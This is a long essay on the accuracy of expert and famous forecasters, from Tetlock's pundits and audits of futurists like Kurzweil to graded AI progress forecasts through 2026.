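Even if fame and inaccuracy are strongly correlated, fame may not cause the inaccuracy. The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* describes a hypothetical media executive choosing between two guests. One balances several arguments and expects little change, while the other describes radicals seizing control of Saudi Arabia and oil prices soaring. The executive has an obvious reason to book the second guest, the hedgehog, who would probably have been just as inaccurate without the invitation. Tetlock also thinks the media encourage overstatement, and says that experts who want attention should be strident rather than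 diffident. Both explanations could be partly right, and a correlation at one point in time can't distinguish between them.

Journalists also call experts on a country when it's in crisis, which is when its future is hardest to predict. The experts in most demand may therefore have faced harder questions.

Another limitation, which matters more for technology, is that part of the foxes' advantage may come from expecting less change. According to CXO Advisory, the experts overestimated the probability of change. In a field where change is faster than most people expect, a hedgehog whose big idea is rapid progress could do better than a fox. Tetlock's finding about who is most accurate might not apply in such a field, though his finding about overconfidence still might.

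### Psychologists in the news

Tetlock's experts gave their forecasts to a researcher and may have made different claims in public. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) began with public statements. They searched 1.8 million online articles about COVID-19 and found 169 from March to May 2020 that contained interviews with or pieces by academic psychologists. In these articles, 213 psychologists made 719 judgments about the pandemic's effects. About 28% were predictions, and the rest were observations about the present.

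Psychologists made 27% of the judgments outside their own area and gave no justification for 47%. When they did give a reason, they usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and referred to research or theory only 21% of the time. Psychologists who wrote their own articles cited research no more often, so journalists weren't simply cutting the science out.

The researchers measured accuracy in separate surveys, in which 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, predicted whether things such as loneliness and violent crime would rise or fall in the United States. The scientists were right 50.5% of the time about changes over six months, where guessing would give 50%, and 35.1% of the time over a year. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well. Yet 203 other Americans, asked whose predictions about such matters would be accurate, rated psychologists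 above most other groups, including politicians.

These percentages cover only ten topics at six months and five at a year, all during one unusual event. Most of the scientists also made the same mistakes, such as expecting life satisfaction to fall, so their forecasts aren't independent tests. On depression, 89% predicted the right direction over six months, but only 9% over a year.

The surveys also don't compare psychologists who appeared in the news with those who didn't, so they can't show that journalists chose the worse forecasters. They do suggest that being an expert whom journalists might quote didn't guarantee accuracy. But Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* that scientists were more accurate if they knew the subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. A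 journalist could ask about all three before quoting a forecast.

### Overconfidence without an audience

If audiences teach forecasters to exaggerate, forecasts that bring no personal publicity should be better calibrated. The Survey of Professional Forecasters offers a rough test. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists at banks and other organisations how likely it is that figures such as economic growth will fall within given ranges, for example 1% to 2%. It publishes the individual answers without names.

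Sandy Campbell and Don Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The economists gave their favored range a 53% chance on average, but it contained the true figure only 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). The blogger Adi Gaskell adds that the economists weren't consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some guessed too high and others too low, so their average forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's. Experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

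Economists at the New York Fed reached a milder conclusion from the same survey. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro describes a method that estimates each economist's full forecast distribution and divides the squared forecast error by its variance. A ratio of 1 means the stated uncertainty was about right. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists' uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below 1, so the economists were slightly too cautious.

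The margins of error are wide, especially for inflation, where the results are compatible with good calibration at every horizon. The matter therefore seems less settled than Campbell and Moore's figures suggest. If overconfidence does grow with distance, that would be a bad sign for forecasts twenty years ahead, but two years is a very short range to extrapolate from.

Practice doesn't seem to cure overconfidence. In *Learning to be overprecise*, Merkle and Schreiber (2024) analysed more than 40,000 forecasts that German finance professionals made over 20 years. The forecast ranges were too narrow throughout. Individuals widened their ranges after an outcome fell outside them and narrowed them after one fell inside, as they should, but never adjusted enough to become well calibrated. The group as a whole didn't improve.

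In *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance*, an earlier study of the same German survey, Deaves, Lei and Schröder found that weaker forecasters of the stock market tended to be overconfident and to make extreme forecasts. This is consistent with the finding that experienced American economists were both more confident and more often right, since some of their extra confidence was justified.

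Publicity can't explain all of this, because the economists in the American survey gain no fame from their individual answers. They may have carried over habits from their public work, or submitted the same forecasts they gave clients. But sincere error seems at least as likely. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) argues that these forecasters overrate the information that only they have. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, forecasters also rely too heavily on private information, but they do it deliberately to win.

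Audiences could still make famous forecasters more overconfident than others, simply by choosing the most confident speakers from a group that was already overconfident.

### How much attention accuracy earns

Accuracy brought few extra followers in the two studies that measured them. On Twitter, even an impossibly accurate record would have brought only a few percent more, and on StockTwits, good investment advice brought none. But neither study shows that audiences prefer people because they are wrong. The professional sports pundits were slightly more accurate than the amateurs, and skilled investors may have been unpopular partly because they seldom posted. The link between fame and worse judgment is clearest among Tetlock's experts, where it is explained by overconfidence or a fondness for big ideas.

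None of these researchers studied long-range technology forecasts. Baseball fans can check a prediction the next morning and investors can check one within weeks, yet both groups mostly chose whom to follow for reasons other than accuracy. People who hear a forecast for 2045 have no result to check, so accuracy is unlikely to matter more to them. Any connection between fame and accuracy among technology forecasters would have to come from something people can judge in advance, such as the quality of the argument or the forecaster's knowledge of the field.

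## Audits of well-known futurists and of early AI predictions

Audits of technology futurists mostly cover books from the 1960s to the 1990s, because many of their predicted dates have passed. The auditors often disagree. Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86% and Luu scored it at 7%, although neither miscounted.

### Grading predictions as written

In 2022, Luu tried to find out which ways of predicting the future had worked, to help decide whom to believe now. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid hand-picking good or bad forecasters.

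Luu graded predictions as written. If a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. A near miss counted as a miss. Predictions that something "may" happen got no grade, because nothing could prove them wrong. Luu was lenient in one way, giving credit for predictions that came true for a reason other than the futurist's.

| Futurist | What Luu graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 correct (7%) |
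| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% correct |
| Michio Kaku, physicist and broadcaster | Part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% correct |
| Gerard O'Neill, advocate of space colonies | Two books from the 1980s | About 0%, from few predictions |
| John Naisbitt, trend analyst | *Megatrends* | Too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler, social critic | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |

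Some of these percentages come from small samples. Kaku's 3% reflects half credit for a single prediction, and full credit would make it 6%, so his sample probably had only about sixteen predictions. Kurzweil's score rises to 7 of 62, or 11%, if borderline cases count. The ranking of the futurists is therefore not very reliable, but all of them scored well below 50%.

The forecasters whose predictions were too vague to score may still have understood something about the future. Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture, such as the shift from an industrial to an information society, was closer to the truth than most of the others'. But a prediction that information will matter more is much easier to get right than a prediction of a price or a date.

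No futurist on the list did well, so Luu looked elsewhere for methods that worked. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry in 2004 and scored 4.5 under the same rule. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Memos from the 1990s by Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders gave no dates to grade them by, but Luu found their picture of the internet's future uncannily accurate.

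Luu warns that this group came from memory, which is a serious weakness because people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right. The tasks also differed, since Yegge mostly forecast five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Kurzweil forecast up to twenty years ahead on almost everything. Caplan usually bets against people with extreme views, and Luu points out that this method would never predict a big change until it was nearly certain. Caplan also only narrowly won his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, as Britain left at the end of that month.

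Inside knowledge didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Steve Ballmer, who led Microsoft after Gates, said the iPhone had no chance of getting a significant market share. Gates was also well known, so the comparison is more between insiders and generalists than between unknown and famous forecasters.

### The errors Luu found

Luu blames the futurists' poor results on a few habits, including that most of them applied one or two big ideas to every subject. Kurzweil's idea was accelerating growth, and he tended to overstate the evidence for it. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the rise at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up.

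The futurists also tended to be very confident. Many assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate, even though undergraduate courses already taught that this was in doubt. A sensible forecast made in 2000 about the computers of 2022 would have been a probability distribution that gave a lot of weight to much slower progress.

Several of the futurists knew little about the subjects they covered. Patrick Dixon predicted that phone calls would become so cheap that companies would stop keeping track of individual calls. But a billing record needs almost no storage, and Dixon himself expected storage to get cheaper. Finally, few of them examined the predictions they got wrong. Yegge, by contrast, thought that readers of Luu's earlier review had graded him too generously.

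These habits closely resemble those of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Luu had written 98% of the audit before reading other people's work on forecasting methods, so the resemblance is some independent support for Tetlock. But Luu diagnosed the errors after learning which predictions had failed, and a failed forecast nearly always looks overconfident afterwards. The audit also doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show that the more certain futurists were less accurate.

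### How one record became 86% and 7%

Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had failed. According to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions for 2009, and that 102 of them (94%) were correct or "essentially correct".

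By October Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions in the same book. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The famous 86% figure counts the first two groups as correct. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two.

The claim became broader as people repeated it. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, apparently from late 2012, applies the figure to the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", although all 147 came from one book and concerned one year. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, published nearly the same sentence. As support, he linked to the Wikipedia list that Luu graded, which contains a different set of predictions.

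In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said 86% of his predictions were correct and 78% were right "exactly to the year". In his 2010 essay, however, he had defended his near misses by saying the predictions were for decades, not years. The futurist Andy Hines accepted Kurzweil's grades as "essentially sound". In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines also graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

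Other people gave much lower grades. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part, according to the *Assessing Kurzweil* post on methods. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, graded more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

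| Grader | Predictions | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Second volunteer group | For 2009, from the same book | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 2020 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 12% true |
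| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% correct |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of predictions. More than half of the predictions Luu graded were for 2019, and Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. Kurzweil's own list also includes easy predictions that Wikipedia's editors left out, such as that portable computers would be lighter and thinner.

Scores also differ because people read the wording of predictions differently. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing among other things a brand of jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to have only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.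 Kurzweil defended a prediction about displays that project images into the eye by saying that some existed. Luu rejected a similar prediction because pilots already had head-mounted displays when Kurzweil made it.

A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second true. That scores 50% if the sentence counts as two predictions and 0% if it counts as one. Suppose a futurist writes many four-part predictions, and each part independently has a 70% chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately will report about 70%, while one who requires all four to be right will report about 24% (0.7⁴).

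Luu's rule is fairer to readers who would act on a prediction as written, since a company that launched a product for driverless cars in 2009 would have gone bankrupt waiting for them. Kurzweil's best argument for partial credit is that a forecast of his can miss its date and still be closer to the truth than his critics' views. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to hold a conversation like a person's. If one passed in 2033, Kurzweil would lose the bet, but he thinks people who expected it to take centuries would have been more wrong. This is a reasonable argument for scoring forecasts by how many years off they were, but not for calling late ones correct.

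The 2020 assessment of Kurzweil's predictions led to a further dispute over how to combine the volunteers' votes. When all the votes were pooled, 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Luu objects to pooling and prefers to average the votes on each statement first. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements count as true and 32 (30%) count as false. Both shares are lower than in the pooled count because averaging pulls every score toward the middle of the scale.

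The volunteers' score of 30% to 42% for Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 seems the most useful estimate, because they had less reason than he did to be generous and they graded what was in his book. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

### Advertising hits and moving dates

Someone who makes enough predictions can become famous for the correct ones. In Luu's example, a forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, while one who makes 30 and gets half right has only 15. People who count successes will prefer the first forecaster, and almost nobody will look up the 480 wrong predictions. Lucky records also arise when many people each make a few forecasts, but this effect requires only one prolific forecaster.

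Patrick Dixon began *Futurewise* by promising more than 500 "key expectations". In a later book, he wrote that *Futurewise* had stood the test of time and listed trends that had continued, such as the falling price of digital technology. He didn't mention his prediction that most new wealth would come from firms with 20 or fewer employees, mostly family-owned.

Admirers can also credit forecasters with correct predictions they never made. Some people say Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularised the geodesic dome, predicted Bitcoin. In the interview they cite, Fuller said the world would adopt a realistic, energy-based accounting system for wealth. Bitcoin uses energy, but Luu found that it has almost none of the properties Fuller described.

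The mathematician John Allen Paulos named this kind of selective recall the Jeane Dixon effect, after an American astrologer. She became famous for predicting in a magazine in 1956 that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and die in office, as John F. Kennedy did. Far fewer people remember that she also predicted the Soviet Union would be the first to put people on the moon.

A forecaster can also repeat a failed prediction with a later date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that they could in principle live indefinitely. By 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, which was 13 years away instead of ten.

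Pessimists have done the same. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He later changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made predictions. Luu looked informally at other well-known pessimists and thought they had been no more accurate than the optimists.

Forecasters are right to change a forecast in response to evidence, but they should also record the miss. To keep such a record, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about technologies such as driverless cars in January 2018, and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is one of those reviews. The public reviews make it hard for him or anyone else to remember only the hits, though they don't make his predictions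 right.

### A kinder verdict on three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction.

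Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, extracted every prediction they could find, and hired people to help grade them. They also rated the predictions' difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts ambiguous results and near misses as wrong.

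| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to read documents and look at photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Many of Heinlein's other correct predictions were that something, such as time travel, would not happen.

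Even on the stricter count, all three did far better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, so near misses can't explain most of the gap. Luu argues that the graders were too generous about what counts as a prediction. They marked as "unambiguously right" a claim that computers "may well" be used to the full to foster creativity, which Luu wouldn't have graded. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. These undated predictions therefore couldn't miss by being a few years early.

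Restricting the comparison to difficult technology predictions with definite dates removes most of these problems, but leaves very few cases. Asimov got 5 right and 1 wrong, Clarke got 6 right and 5 wrong, and Heinlein got his only one wrong. Asimov's record is encouraging, but it covers only six predictions, and the people who rated their difficulty already knew what had happened.

Karnofsky distinguishes forecasters who are overconfident from those who know nothing. One of his examples is *The Year 2000* (1967) by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, a celebrated work of professional futurism. A 2002 study by Richard Albright judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener meant to express 90% to 95% confidence. If so, their Brier score (lower is better) was between 0.45 and 0.50. Had they stated 45% confidence in the same forecasts, it would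 have been 0.25, so about half of their penalty came from overconfidence.

On this view, the record of famous futurists is better evidence that they exaggerated their certainty than that they knew little. But neither Luu nor Karnofsky has a baseline for how hard the predictions were to get right.

### Whether less famous forecasts did better

Karnofsky mentions two papers on forecasts that never had a large audience, though he had read only their abstracts. The forecasts' overall accuracy was 76% in one paper and 37% in the other. Kahn and Wiener's 45% falls between these figures.

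Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues found in 2013 that technology forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and covered shorter time spans. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged them quite accurate overall. The forecasters were specialists writing about their own field, like Luu's insiders. Knowledge of the subject could explain why both groups did well, whether or not fame affects accuracy.

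*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, compares futurists with the educated opinion of their time, based on its author's impressions from reading old predictions. According to the post, educated opinion has usually underestimated what technology would make possible, while futurists have judged this better but often expected advances too soon. If this is right, a famous futurist may be more accurate than an ordinary well-informed person about whether something will happen, but less accurate about when.

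A fair test would have famous and unknown people answer the same questions at the same time. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, and remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would show whether Kurzweil knew more than his readers. The audits show that many famous futurists were inaccurate and claimed too much, but without such a comparison they can't show that obscure futurists were any better.

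### AI predictions before 2020

The best-known early AI predictions were bold and confident. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation.

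Both predictions are famous today largely because they failed, and critics of AI still quote them as warnings. This is also selective recall, but of misses. Sceptics have become famous for their views too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions closely, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Kurzweil's forecasts.

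*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a less selective picture, using a database of 257 AI predictions dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Many people repeated this finding, but it came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist, was among the experts. Armstrong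 and Sotala agreed this was a mistake, and Armstrong produced new figures.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny, and the 13% in the last row may represent a single person. But the differences are large enough to suggest that people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that studies AI forecasts, points out that optimists are more likely to enter the field.

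People who predict earlier dates for AI also seem more likely to announce them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the database, leaves out duplicates and other doubtful entries and contains 65 predictions. Researchers compared these public statements with surveys, in which similar people gave dates because they were asked. The survey dates were roughly a decade later, though about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that the AI forecasts people hear are bolder than the ones experts hold, but it doesn't show that the public forecasts are less accurate.

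Another limitation of the database is that its failed predictions include too many short-range ones, whatever the quality of the reasoning behind them, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 if it was for the year 2000, but not if it was for 2050. Armstrong and Sotala's finding that failed predictions looked much like current ones is therefore weaker evidence against the current ones than it seems.

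Later predictions may do better than Simon's. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2025 to 2035. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. They also say that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test anyone's calibration. Even if AGI arrives by 2035, the forecasters of 2010 won't necessarily deserve much credit, because anyone who had said "about twenty years" every year since 1965 would also have made a correct prediction by then.

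## Scorecards of AI forecasts made since 2021

Nobody can grade forecasts of AGI for the 2030s yet, but since 2021 people have made many smaller predictions about AI, often with numbers and deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. The results look contradictory. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website's record of well-known predictions, listed five settled ones. One had come true, and the other four had predicted too much. Seven weeks later, the writer Benjamin Todd concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that nearly everyone had expected too little.

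### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the first two forecasts in the table are his.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
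|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by end of 2026 | 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
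| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders usually overestimated it, but only slightly. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

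He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark scores. When AI is improving steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so people who add the same few points each year will underestimate progress. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may instead be too high.

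The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lets readers check forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. When this round of LEAP opened on 20 April 2026, the horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

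The experts' figure implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* team was by then using a doubling time of four months, which would give a horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of December. But forecasts made by extending the trend a little earlier were also too low. In late 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated that METR's data implied a horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos reached that level about eight months early.

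The same round doesn't fit Todd's ranking of the groups. By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. AGI here means AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. Both groups thought it 80% likely to arrive before 2100, and assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters had also raised their expectations for AI more since the summer of 2025. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, their average expectation for AI in 2040 had risen by 0.39, and the experts' by 0.20.

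### Where experts beat superforecasters, and where they didn't

Todd's ranking fits older forecasts better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters assigned to what AI later achieved.

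| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating these as yes-or-no forecasts gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering "50%" every time.

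Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

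The experts expected more change in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is good evidence that predicting large changes is not a skill in itself, since it helps when a field is moving quickly and a forecaster has to know which fields those are.

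Some forecasters judged the speed of AI progress correctly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey by AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
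| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 could start from that model's score of 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that some people answered before the announcement. o3's score was already higher than their median forecast for the end of 2025.

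These forecasters were also an unusual group, mostly junior people in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. According to Epoch AI, those who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who gave later dates, though chance could explain the difference.

### An open problem solved decades early

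The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. An AI-found proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

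LEAP's experts came closer, but they also expected a long wait. Their median estimate in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was a 60% chance by 2040, even though substantial help from AI would have been enough to count. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

The wording of such questions can shift the answer by years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so someone who foresaw the proofs of 2026 exactly could still have given a later date.

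Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Todd recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one striking success is weak evidence of skill, for the reasons that Denrell and Fang gave. The researchers' median of 2054 doesn't prove that they were overconfident, either, because a median doesn't show how much probability they put on the first few years.

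### How fast reality moved through AI 2027

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions for particular months, so its authors can measure how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, while 50% means that a change expected to take 12 months takes 24.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first grading, gave an overall figure of about 65%, but individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted such valuations in June.

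The figure of 65% depends on how one combines the results. The authors averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors consider less informative than AI's abilities, so they preferred the lower figure, which was also less flattering to them. On METR's time horizon, progress was 104% of the forecast pace when compared with a run of the authors' forecasting model, and 66% when compared with the line they had originally published, which contained an error.

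By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the forecast pace, depending on the method. Kokotajlo used 75%, which means that something forecast to take a year takes 16 months. Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in the grading, because the project had since dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The project calculates that AI good enough for a leading company to prefer it to its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the forecast pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

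The scenario's revenue figure has since turned out too low. It forecast $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion. The company's accounts support his estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is a rate of about $67 billion a year.

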